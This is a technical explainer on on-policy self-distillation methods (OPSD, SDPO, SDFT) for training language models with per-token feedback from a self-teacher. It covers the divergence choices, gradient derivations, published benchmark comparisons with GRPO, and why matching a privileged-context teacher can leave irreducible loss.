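# Dense per-token feedback in reinforcement learning for language models: why it can amplify drift and when it fails

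## Outcome rewards, per-token feedback and the self-teacher

Dense per-token feedback trains a large language model by correcting each token of an answer, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole answer a single score. In the version researchers studied most in 2026, a second copy of the model, given extra information such as a worked solution or an error message, provides the corrections by rating each token the first copy wrote. The model learns quickly from few answers, but the method can also make it drift from its earlier behaviour, and some training runs collapse.

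A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a symbol or a line break. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries, and samples one. In reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trying actions and scoring the results, a rule for choosing the next action is called a policy, so the language model is a policy. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training, and the prefix is the part of the answer already written before the next token.

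### One score for a whole answer

Zhao, Xie and colleagues, in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, illustrate their method with a small problem: find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The answer is 14, and a simple program can check it. Training with verifiable rewards uses such a checker to give each rollout an outcome reward, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same problem and compares them. Rollout *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, gets the advantage

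$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and every token in the rollout gets that same number. If two of eight rollouts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of a correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each token of a wrong one −0.58. A positive advantage raises the token's probability after that prefix; a negative one lowers it. The full objective also limits how much a single update can gain by moving a probability, and adds a penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model.

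If a rollout correctly writes f′(x) = 6x + 2 but then miscalculates 6·2 + 2 as 16, GRPO gives the correct derivative the same negative advantage as the arithmetic error. This undeserved penalty tends to average out over many rollouts, since the correct derivative also appears in successful answers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses a version of GRPO that omits division by the standard deviation, and describes its advantages as unbiased with respect to expected reward. However, the advantages are noisy, so GRPO needs a great many samples.

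Training on outcome rewards also stalls when all rollouts in a group are right or all are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. More attempts don't help if the model never solves the problem. In a GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, Zhao and colleagues found that within 100 steps more than half of the batches had no spread in reward. One remedy is a process reward model, a separately trained model that scores each step of the reasoning, but its training labels are very expensive.

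### A teacher for the student's own mistakes

Distillation gets a richer signal from a second model, the teacher. At each position, the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens, which carries information about the alternatives as well as the chosen token. In classic distillation, the student trains on text written by the teacher or a person. In use, however, it must continue from its own prefixes, including any errors, and its training contained no examples of how to do that. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites older work on imitation learning, which found that in the worst case a small imitation error ε can grow into a total error of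 order εT² over T steps. This quadratic growth matters for reasoning answers because they run to thousands of tokens.

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by having the student produce the rollout. The teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each of the student's prefixes, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher doesn't generate any text, so it needs only one pass through the network. Song and Zheng state that the theoretical benefit requires a teacher that can recover from the student's mistakes.

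*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, it improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as conventional distillation did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic reasoning.

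The score at a token measures how unlikely the token is under the teacher given the prefix, which is different from whether the token is wrong. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. A 235-billion-parameter teacher that answers the question correctly heavily penalized tokens that opened the misleading phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

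### Measuring the gap

"Moving the student towards the teacher" needs a measure of distance between two distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a given prefix, with teacher probabilities T and student probabilities S over vocabulary entries *v*, the forward and reverse versions are

$$D_{KL}(T\,\|\,S) = \sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)}, \qquad D_{KL}(S\,\|\,T) = \sum_v S(v)\log\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}.$$

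Both are zero when the distributions agree, but they weigh disagreements differently. The generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, M = βT + (1 − β)S, where β lies between 0 and 1:

$$JSD_\beta = \beta\, D_{KL}(T\,\|\,M) + (1-\beta)\, D_{KL}(S\,\|\,M).$$

Say the student has reached the last step of the derivative problem and is split evenly between "14" and "16". With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats, two possible teachers yield these values:

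| Teacher's probabilities for "14" and "16" | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon (β = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.19 |

The reverse KL triples because it weights by the student's probabilities, and half of the student's probability is on a token that has almost none under the second teacher. As the teacher's 0.01 approaches zero, the reverse KL grows without limit, while the forward KL in this example never passes 0.69. Forward KL becomes very large in the opposite case, when a token is likely under the teacher but has almost no probability under the student. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded for any two distributions.

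Forward KL trains a student to cover all the options to which the teacher assigns substantial probability, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one of them. Agarwal and colleagues found that output became less varied as they moved from forward to reverse KL, and that the best choice depended on the task. Reverse KL is also convenient because it is an average over the student's own distribution. It can therefore be estimated from the token the student sampled, and the teacher needs to supply only the probability of that token at each position.

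### The same model with the solution in view

All of this requires a better model to learn from, which a laboratory training its strongest model may not have. Self-distillation instead uses the same model as both student and teacher, but gives the teacher a different prompt. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the student's prompt contains the derivative problem and the word "Answer:". The teacher's prompt contains the same problem, then a reference solution (differentiate to get 6x + 2, evaluate at 2 to get 14), then a request to understand that solution and solve the problem in its own way, and then "Answer:". The student writes a rollout, the training program appends it to the teacher's prompt, and the same network computes a second set of probabilities for the rollout's tokens.

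The solution is the privileged context, meaning information that is available in training but not in use. The model conditioned on this context is the self-teacher. On-policy self-distillation trains the student to match the self-teacher along the student's own rollouts. The self-teacher's weights may stay fixed or follow the student's during training. In either case, each update treats the self-teacher's predictions as given and changes only the student's.

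For the rollout that ended in 16, a self-teacher with 14 in its context should ideally assign a low probability to "16" and leave the probability of "6x + 2" roughly unchanged. The correction would then apply to the mistake, even if all eight rollouts failed. This isn't guaranteed, because a solution in the prompt can change any prediction that follows, including predictions about phrasing and length that are irrelevant to the sum.

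The claim that the extra context makes the model more accurate is much better supported. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct requests that call for the right software tool. The model solved 42% of them on its own and all of them when given an expert demonstration for each request. A perfect score is not very informative when the demonstration shows what to do, so the researchers also read 50 of the model's reasoning traces. They judged the reasoning valid in every one, which is some evidence that the model wasn't just copying.

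### From context distillation to OPSD, SDPO and SDFT

The idea of a model teaching itself through a better prompt predates the on-policy version. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) aimed to preserve the benefit of long instructions after they were removed from the prompt. An 11-billion-parameter model answered with the task description and examples in its prompt, and the same model was then trained to produce those answers without them. On ten language tasks, the uninstructed model's score, measured by word overlap with reference answers, rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the instructed teacher. But the student still trained on text the teacher had written, so the mismatch with the text it would produce itself remained.

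Agarwal's group then developed on-policy distillation with separate teachers, and Thinking Machines Lab popularized it in October 2025 with a recipe that needs only a small change to existing reinforcement learning code. In January 2026, three papers combined on-policy distillation with a self-teacher. On-policy self-distillation in the narrow sense (OPSD), from Zhao and colleagues, uses the reference solutions in a mathematics dataset. Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, needs no reference solutions. Its self-teacher receives a successful rollout from the same group if there is one, and otherwise the environment's feedback, such as a runtime error with the line that caused it. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld and colleagues, uses a different expert demonstration for each query, whereas context distillation typically used one fixed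 set of instructions.

The papers describe themselves as concurrent, though Hübotter and Shenfeld co-wrote both SDPO and SDFT. The methods also differ in their choice of divergence. OPSD's main recipe uses forward KL, while SDPO uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for stability. SDFT derives its method from reverse KL but reports that forward KL worked best in practice.

### Released models use separate teachers

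On-policy distillation is now a common production method, but its use does not by itself show that self-distillation works. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results for Qwen3 from Qwen's technical report. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% using about 1,800. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation, while Fu, Huang and colleagues refer more loosely to on-policy distillation or close variants.

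*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that first trains separate copies of the model as specialists, mostly through reinforcement learning in one domain each. The student then generates rollouts and receives per-token feedback from the specialist that fits the prompt, with an outcome reward added by default. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, about the same as its best teacher's 93.9%. On the web-browsing test BrowseComp, however, it scored 45.4%, below the teacher's 51.7%, and on one creative-writing measure its score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

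DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, replaced a mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialists, for models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pattern with twelve teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) also switches off outcome rewards during the merging stage.

In these multi-teacher pipelines, the teacher gets the same prompt as the student. Its advantage is in its weights, usually as a result of training with outcome rewards, so it needs no extra help in the prompt. A self-teacher's advantage comes from a text that the student will never have. Success with specialist teachers at trillion-parameter scale is therefore weak evidence about self-distillation. The evidence for self-distillation itself comes almost entirely from models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

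The one borderline case is MiMo, whose pool of teachers may include the student itself, which was the best available teacher on several benchmarks. But the formula gives this teacher no privileged context. A frozen copy of the student reading the same prompt makes exactly the same predictions as the student at the start, so it can only pull the student back toward its starting point as training proceeds. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the later MiMo-V2.5 as using a frozen snapshot in this way to limit drift.

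### Two senses of drift

Drift here means movement of the trained model away from the base policy, the model as it was before this training. Researchers measure drift in outputs, meaning changes in what the model writes, by KL divergence from the base model or by simpler quantities such as answer length. They measure drift in weights by how far the network's parameters moved or how many of them moved. On weight drift, Thinking Machines Lab cites work from 2025 in which reinforcement learning changed only small subnetworks of a model.

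A model's outputs and weights can change independently. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved from its base behaviour on the tool-use task. Conventional fine-tuning on the demonstrations moved it 1.26 nats. Showing the model a demonstration in its prompt moved it 0.68 nats without changing its weights. Weights can also change without affecting outputs. In a network with two successive linear layers, for example, doubling the weights of one and halving those of the next leaves the outputs the same. A claim that some method "drifts less" therefore means little without knowing whether weights or outputs were measured, and on what prompts.

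A model drifts whenever it learns, so drift is not necessarily damage. It matters whether the drift improved the model and what limits it. GRPO's objective limits drift explicitly by penalizing movement away from the reference model. *Motif 3* drops both this penalty and the outcome rewards in its distillation stage, so the student stays near the base model mainly because its teachers are close to that model.

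## How the per-token signal becomes an update

### One training step

A self-distillation step begins like a GRPO step: the model samples answers to a batch of questions. The two methods differ in how they score those answers. In the science and tool-use runs of Hübotter and colleagues, each SDPO step takes 32 questions and eight rollouts per question. The training program then does the following with each rollout:

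1. It runs the checker and keeps the result, such as a pass, a failure or an error message.
2. It writes the teacher's prompt, which holds the question, a successful rollout or the environment's feedback, and an instruction to solve the original question correctly.
3. It appends the student's rollout to that prompt and runs the network over the whole text once, which yields the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position.
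4. It compares these with the student's probabilities at the same positions and adds up the divergences.
5. It adjusts the model's weights to shrink the total.

In the last step, only the student's side of the comparison changes the weights, a restriction called a stop-gradient. Without it, training could also close the gap between the two by moving the teacher towards the student, and the model would learn to ignore the feedback.

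If the rollout passed, SDPO puts it into the teacher's prompt as the correct solution. The teacher then rates text that is already in its prompt, so it will usually give those tokens higher probabilities than the student does, and the update reinforces the answer.

The result depends heavily on what the teacher's prompt contains. On programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 39.9% after 60 steps when the prompt included only the environment's output, 42.6% with only a successful rollout, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt lowered the result to 44.5%. When the teacher wrote its own answers with the failed attempt in its prompt, 30% of them produced the same environment output as that attempt, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out.

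### The loss and its gradient

Let S_t(v) and T_t(v) be the student's and the teacher's probabilities for vocabulary entry *v* at position *t* of a rollout, both computed after the same prefix. The SDPO loss for one rollout is the reverse KL added up over positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \sum_v S_t(v)\,\log\frac{S_t(v)}{T_t(v)}$$

with T held constant. OPSD, in the revised version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, averages the forward KL over the *n* positions instead:

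$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_v T_t(v)\,\log\frac{T_t(v)}{S_t(v)}$$

Training minimizes the average of either loss over questions and rollouts.

To get the gradient of the SDPO loss, differentiate each product. S appears twice, once as the weight and once inside the logarithm. The part that comes from the logarithm is the sum over *v* of the changes in S(v), and this is zero because probabilities always add up to one. Rewriting the remaining part with the identity ∇S = S ∇log S gives

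$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\sum_t \sum_v S_t(v)\,A_t(v)\,\nabla\log S_t(v), \qquad A_t(v) = \log\frac{T_t(v)}{S_t(v)}.$$

The update is a standard policy gradient, which changes the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage. Here each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. It is positive where the teacher's extra context made the token more likely, negative where the context made it less likely, and zero where the context made no difference. Because the update has the standard form, an engineer with working GRPO code can keep most of that code and swap in the new advantages.

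GRPO computes one advantage per rollout and applies it only to the tokens the student sampled. SDPO also assigns advantages to tokens the student did not sample. If it uses the 100 most likely tokens at each position plus one entry for all the others combined, a 500-token answer gets 50,500 separate advantages. SDPO's advantages also shrink as the student approaches a given teacher, while GRPO's depend only on rewards.

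### One position by hand

Suppose three tokens are possible at some position. The student gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1; the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

| | Token a | Token b | Token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Teacher | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Token advantage | −0.693 | +0.693 | 0 |
| Gradient on the logit | +0.291 | −0.270 | −0.021 |

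The reverse KL is 0.6 × 0.693 − 0.3 × 0.693 + 0 = 0.208. The last row concerns the logits, the raw scores that the network produces for each token before it converts them to probabilities. For the logit *z* of token *k*, *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(S\,\|\,T)}{\partial z_k} = S(k)\left[\log\frac{S(k)}{T(k)} - D_{KL}(S\,\|\,T)\right].$$

For token a, the gradient is 0.6 × (0.693 − 0.208) = 0.291. Training moves against the gradient, so the logit of a falls and the logit of b rises.

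Token c also rises slightly, even though the student and teacher give it the same probability and its advantage is therefore zero. A token's logit rises whenever its advantage is above the student's average advantage at that position, which equals minus the reverse KL, here −0.208. A token that the teacher rates slightly lower than the student does can therefore still rise, as long as its advantage is above that average.

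Subtracting the gradient once from the three logits changes the student's probabilities to about 0.475, 0.417 and 0.108, and reduces the reverse KL from 0.208 to 0.075. A real update is less precise because it changes weights that the model uses at every position and for every other question.

### Choosing the divergence

For other divergences, the update has the same form but a different advantage. For forward KL, the advantage is T/S − 1. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence with β = ½, it is ½ log(M/S), where M is the average of T and S.

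| Divergence | Advantage of token a | Advantage of token b | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −0.693 | +0.693 | none |
| Forward KL | −0.500 | +1.000 | −1 |
| Jensen–Shannon (β = ½) | −0.144 | +0.203 | −0.347 |

Only reverse KL gives a per-token advantage with no lower bound, which may be part of the reason SDPO is more stable with Jensen–Shannon. Hübotter and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon for science and tool use but kept reverse KL for programming, so the exact log(T/S) advantage applies only to their programming runs. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) likewise presents its equations in reverse KL but trains with a Jensen–Shannon variant.

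At the worked position, the choice between forward and reverse KL hardly matters. The forward KL gradient on a logit is S − T, which is 0.300, −0.300 and 0 here, close to the reverse KL values. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that, in general, the two gradients agree to first order when student and teacher are close, so any difference in behaviour must come from positions where they are far apart.

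If the student instead gives token b a probability of only 0.001 and token a 0.899, with the teacher unchanged, the forward KL gradient on b is −0.599. The reverse KL gradient is about −0.007, roughly 80 times smaller, because its formula multiplies each term by the student's probability for that token. Reverse KL is therefore good at suppressing tokens the student already produces but poor at teaching it tokens it almost never produces. *OPSRD* (2026) gives this as its reason for using forward KL.

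Zhao and colleagues compared the three divergences on Qwen3-1.7B with AIME 2025 problems, using the same cap on individual contributions for each divergence. Scores are average accuracy over 12 attempts per problem. The untrained model scored 36.7%.

| Divergence | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| Reverse KL | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon (β = ½) | 36.9% | 39.0% |

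Forward KL was clearly ahead at step 50, but its lead over Jensen–Shannon shrank from 7.0 points to 2.1 by step 100, so part of the difference may be in how fast they learn. The result also comes from only one small model and one set of 30 problems.

The rest of the field hasn't settled on forward KL. *PACED* (2026) uses reverse KL for self-distillation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on the grounds that a self-teacher is already close to its student, and uses forward KL only with a stronger external teacher. *LEAF-OPD* found forward KL better when useful feedback was confined to the early tokens, and suggests that both directions may work with richer feedback. OPSD trains on only the first 1,024 tokens of each answer, which would be consistent with that finding. Zucchet and Linderman offer a different explanation. Privileged context makes the teacher's predictions more concentrated, while forward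 KL leaves the student's predictions more spread out than the teacher's. The settings that worked best in their self-distillation runs offset this concentration.

### Full vocabulary, top tokens or one token

Computing the loss over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory. For an 8,000-token answer and a 100,000-entry vocabulary, it requires 800 million numbers for the student and another 800 million for the teacher. The alternative that needs the least memory uses only log(T/S) for the token the student sampled at each position.

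For reverse KL, the sampled gradient equals the exact gradient on average. At the worked position, the student samples a 60% of the time, which gives a gradient of (0.277, −0.208, −0.069) on the three logits. It samples b 30% of the time, which gives (0.416, −0.485, 0.069), and c 10% of the time, which gives a gradient of zero. The average of these, weighted by frequency, is the exact gradient (0.291, −0.270, −0.021).

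A single sample is much less informative, though. When the student samples a, the update pushes a down and raises b three times as much as c, because the student already gives b three times the probability of c. The teacher's high probability for b has no influence until the student samples b.

Top-K versions compromise by treating only the K most likely tokens individually. SDPO keeps the student's 100 most likely tokens for science and tool use, or 20 for programming, and combines the rest into a single tail entry. If the teacher gives a high probability to a token outside that set, the loss raises the tail's total probability rather than that token's specifically.

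In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead keep the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and rescale both distributions to sum to one within that set. Without the rescaling, training collapsed quickly. In a small simulated model, Zucchet and Linderman found that the spread of the student's predictions depended on how the tokens outside the set were handled and on whether the student or the teacher picked the set.

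Two comparisons favour using more of the distribution, but neither is a clean test. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with full-vocabulary matching and with a sampled-token signal, then measured how often at least one of eight attempts was right. Full-vocabulary matching scored 84.1% on AIME 2025 and 60.0% on HMMT 2025, compared with 82.1% and 57.3% for the sampled-token version. The sampled-token version uses a reverse KL signal, so the two runs may have differed in divergence as well as in the number of tokens compared at each position. The same figures appear in the first version of the paper, whose default loss was Jensen–Shannon, so the comparison probably predates the current recipe.

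Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, with OpenThinker3-7B as an external teacher. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, their top-K method scored 41.7% and sampled-token training scored 36.4%. But the two models split some special markers into tokens differently, which can make a correct token look wrong. After the researchers masked those markers, sampled-token training reached 40.7% and the top-K method 41.5%. A self-teacher always splits text the same way as its student, so for self-distillation the relevant gap is closer to one point than to five. The loss alone does not explain the remaining gap, because only the top-K runs excluded very unlikely tokens when sampling rollouts.

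### What a token does to the rest of the answer

The student generates the prefixes, so changing its weights changes which prefixes it will generate next time. The per-token gradient omits this effect because the derivation above treated the prefixes as given.

Say the student can begin a solution by route A or route B, and both student and teacher give each route a probability of one half. Every advantage at this position is zero, so the per-token gradient is zero as well. Suppose now that the divergence at the next position is 0.1 after A and 1.5 after B. A student trying to minimize its total divergence over the whole answer should choose A more often. The complete gradient includes a term for this:

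$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{KL}(S_t\,\|\,T_t)\;\nabla\log P(\text{prefix}_t)\right]$$

where P is the student's probability of writing that prefix. In the example the extra term adds 0.35 to the gradient on B's logit and subtracts 0.35 from the gradient on A's, so training would shift the student towards A. Per-token training corrects the student after it has taken route B but never discourages it from taking that route.

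Researchers drop the term because it is noisy. It makes each token's update depend on everything that happens later in the rollout, most of which has little to do with that token. For an answer of T tokens, Fu and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on the variance of the gradient that grows as T² without the term and as T⁴ with it. The variance in real training may be far below these bounds.

They also built a toy test in which a network of about 4,000 parameters learned to move a point along a line towards one of two targets. A setting controlled the weight given to later disagreement. With this weight at zero, the network moved the point towards the correct target in all three runs. At full weight, the point often drifted off and settled in the wrong place, and in several runs the gradient variance was at least ten times as high.

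The evidence from language models is thinner. Hübotter and colleagues tried the complete gradient in SDPO and saw no measurable gain.

### Why a likely token is not necessarily a useful one

Even the complete gradient would only minimize the divergence from the teacher, which is a different goal from getting answers right. In reinforcement learning, a token's true advantage is the average reward if the student writes that token and carries on as usual, minus the average reward if it picks the token by its usual probabilities. log(T/S) doesn't measure this advantage because it contains no reward.

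Suppose that at the worked position all three tokens lead to a correct answer equally often, and b happens to be the wording of the reference solution. The gradient of expected reward is then zero, but self-distillation still raises b and lowers a by the amounts in the table. This shift is bias rather than noise, because the teacher gives the same probabilities every time that prefix is paired with that solution, so collecting more rollouts won't average it away.

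The two goals would be much better aligned if the teacher's distribution were the student's distribution over its successful rollouts. By Bayes' rule, T/S would then be the chance of success after writing the token divided by the chance before it. The rise from 0.3 to 0.6 would mean that writing b doubles the student's chance of success. A model with a solution in its prompt may come close to that distribution, but the loss does not measure how close it comes. SDPO uses the reward only to select which rollouts can serve as solutions in the teacher's prompt. OPSD never grades the student's answers.

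In exchange, the signal is steadier. When the prompt includes a reference solution, the teacher's rating of a token depends only on the text up to that point, so, unlike in GRPO, an arithmetic slip at the end of a rollout cannot lower the rating of a correct derivative near the start. Hübotter and colleagues compare this to a trade-off in reinforcement learning, where advantages estimated from a model's own predictions are biased but usually vary less than those computed from final outcomes.

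*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) tries to remove the bias by weighting each teacher-proposed token according to its effect on the student's expected reward, so tokens that lower the expected reward get negative weights. Measuring this effect directly would require sampling new student continuations after each proposed token, which self-distillation was meant to avoid.

### How much denser feedback helped

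Hübotter and colleagues gave SDPO and an improved version of GRPO five hours of training each on undergraduate science questions and tool use. Neither method received any feedback beyond right or wrong, so SDPO's teacher worked from successful rollouts. Across tasks and two models, SDPO reached 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The individual scores, in percent, are more uneven than the averages suggest:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
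|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of the total difference, and SDPO's average lead over the other eight comparisons is less than half a point. These scores use one set of settings for each method. When the researchers tuned each method separately for each model and task, GRPO's chemistry score with Olmo rose to 67.7%, but SDPO took leads of six to eight points in physics. SDPO still trailed GRPO in biology with both models.

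The programming result is stronger. On the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, averaged over three runs. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generated answers. Both models were trained on the benchmark's own problems, using a random half of the tests for feedback and the full set for scoring. The comparison between the two methods is therefore fair, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on new problems.

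SDPO gives denser credit than GRPO and also uses the text of error messages, which GRPO cannot. To separate the two effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each rollout, so that every token got the same credit, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helps even without dense credit. Performance improved when each position got its own credit based only on the most likely token there, and improved further when credit was spread over the 100 most likely tokens. All three versions used the same feedback, so this comparison is the most direct evidence that density itself is useful.

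The revised OPSD results come from competition mathematics. The figures are average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 |

Every model got worse when fine-tuned on the reference solutions but improved when the same solutions were used as privileged context. OPSD beats GRPO by a large margin only on the smallest model, and by less than one point on the other two. Its reduction in computation is more impressive, because it samples one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO samples eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The researchers reported the best checkpoint for each method, which makes both look better.

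### Does the method need a capable model?

A self-teacher is limited by the model's ability to use what is in its prompt, which generally improves with size. The SDPO results are consistent with this. On LiveCodeBench, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO for the smallest Qwen3 models but much better for the larger ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, it beat GRPO at 7 billion parameters but did worse at 1.5 billion. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the method suits stronger base models, and they found that mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3.

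The two versions of the OPSD paper give conflicting evidence on whether self-distillation needs a sufficiently capable model. In the first, OPSD averaged 30.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, just below GRPO's 30.5%, and Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that it does. In the revision, the same model shows by far the largest gain. Between the two versions, they replaced Jensen–Shannon divergence with forward KL, added clipping, lowered the learning rate and changed the prompts. The first version's prompts had accidentally put the teacher's text in Qwen3's chat format but not the student's.

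A small model's failure under one recipe does not establish a minimum size. The type of privileged context may matter as much as model size. OPSD's teacher has a complete worked solution in its prompt, while SDPO's teacher may have only an error message on a hard programming problem. Working out which earlier token caused a crash is harder for a small model than following a solution. No experiment here varies model size and type of feedback together, and none uses a model larger than 8 billion parameters.

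## Why matching a better-informed teacher can fail to improve the student

When the privileged context varies in ways the student cannot predict from the question, the student can never match the self-teacher exactly. A student that moves closer to a better teacher can also get worse at the task.

### What training can and cannot remove

Suppose a question has two equally common solutions, one by substitution and one by factoring. With the substitution solution in its prompt, the teacher gives the first word a 0.9 probability of being "Substitute" and a 0.1 probability of being "Factor". With the factoring solution, these probabilities are reversed. The student has only the question, so it must use the same probabilities in both cases.

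Let T_r(v) be the teacher's probability for token *v* with reference *r* in its prompt, S(v) the student's probability, and T̄(v) the average of T_r(v) over references. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, split the average forward KL by inserting T̄ into the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\sum_v T_r(v)\log\frac{T_r(v)}{S(v)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\sum_v T_r(v)\log\frac{T_r(v)}{\bar T(v)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_r\left[\sum_v T_r(v)\log\frac{\bar T(v)}{S(v)}\right]$$

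In the last term, the logarithm is the same for every reference, so averaging turns T_r into T̄. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[D_{KL}(T_r\,\|\,S)\right] = I(Y;R) + D_{KL}(\bar T\,\|\,S).$$

I(Y;R) is the mutual information between the next token and the reference, given the question and the prefix. It measures how much, on average, the reference changes the teacher's prediction. S does not appear in it, so training the student cannot reduce it when the teacher is fixed. Training can remove only the other part, by making S match T̄.

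In the example, T̄ is 0.5 for each word. A student that matches T̄ still has a loss of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats, whichever reference comes up. The forward KL gradient on a logit is S − T, so the gradient on "Substitute" is −0.4 when the reference uses substitution and +0.4 when it uses factoring. These gradients cancel on average, but each update still pushes the student towards one method or the other.

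For the specialist teachers in production pipelines, which have no privileged context, the irreducible term is zero.

### The best available compromise

Under forward KL, the best student is T̄, the arithmetic mean of the teachers. Reverse KL leads to a different compromise. Averaging it over references gives

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[D_{KL}(S\,\|\,T_r)\right] = D_{KL}(S\,\|\,G) - \log Z, \qquad G(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_r[\log T_r(v)]\right),$$

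where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The best student is now G, the normalized geometric mean. In the two-word example G is again 0.5 for each word, with an irreducible loss of 0.511 nats. Adding a third possible word separates the two means:

| First word | Teacher with substitution | Teacher with factoring | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Substitute" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.339 |
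| "Factor" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.339 |
| "Perhaps" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.322 |

Reverse KL raises the probability of "Perhaps" to almost a third, although neither teacher favours it, because the geometric mean penalizes a word heavily if even one teacher gives it a very low probability. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the student's optimum as a consensus weaker than any individual teacher.

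The forward KL student picks one of two good methods, which looks more sensible, but it writes its rollouts without the reference. After it has written "Substitute", half of the training examples still pair that prefix with the factoring solution. In those examples, the teacher has to score a substitution argument with a factoring argument in its prompt.

### When each question has only one reference

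Many training sets contain only one reference solution per question. The question then determines the reference, so the average over references includes only that one, and the mutual information is formally zero. A large enough student could reach zero loss by memorizing the reference solution to each question.

Yang and colleagues anticipate this and answer that the reference remains uncertain to the student, which can neither see it nor derive it with certainty. This is a fair description of the student's position, but it weakens their claim that the gap persists regardless of the student's capacity, because whether the reference is uncertain now depends on what the student can work out.

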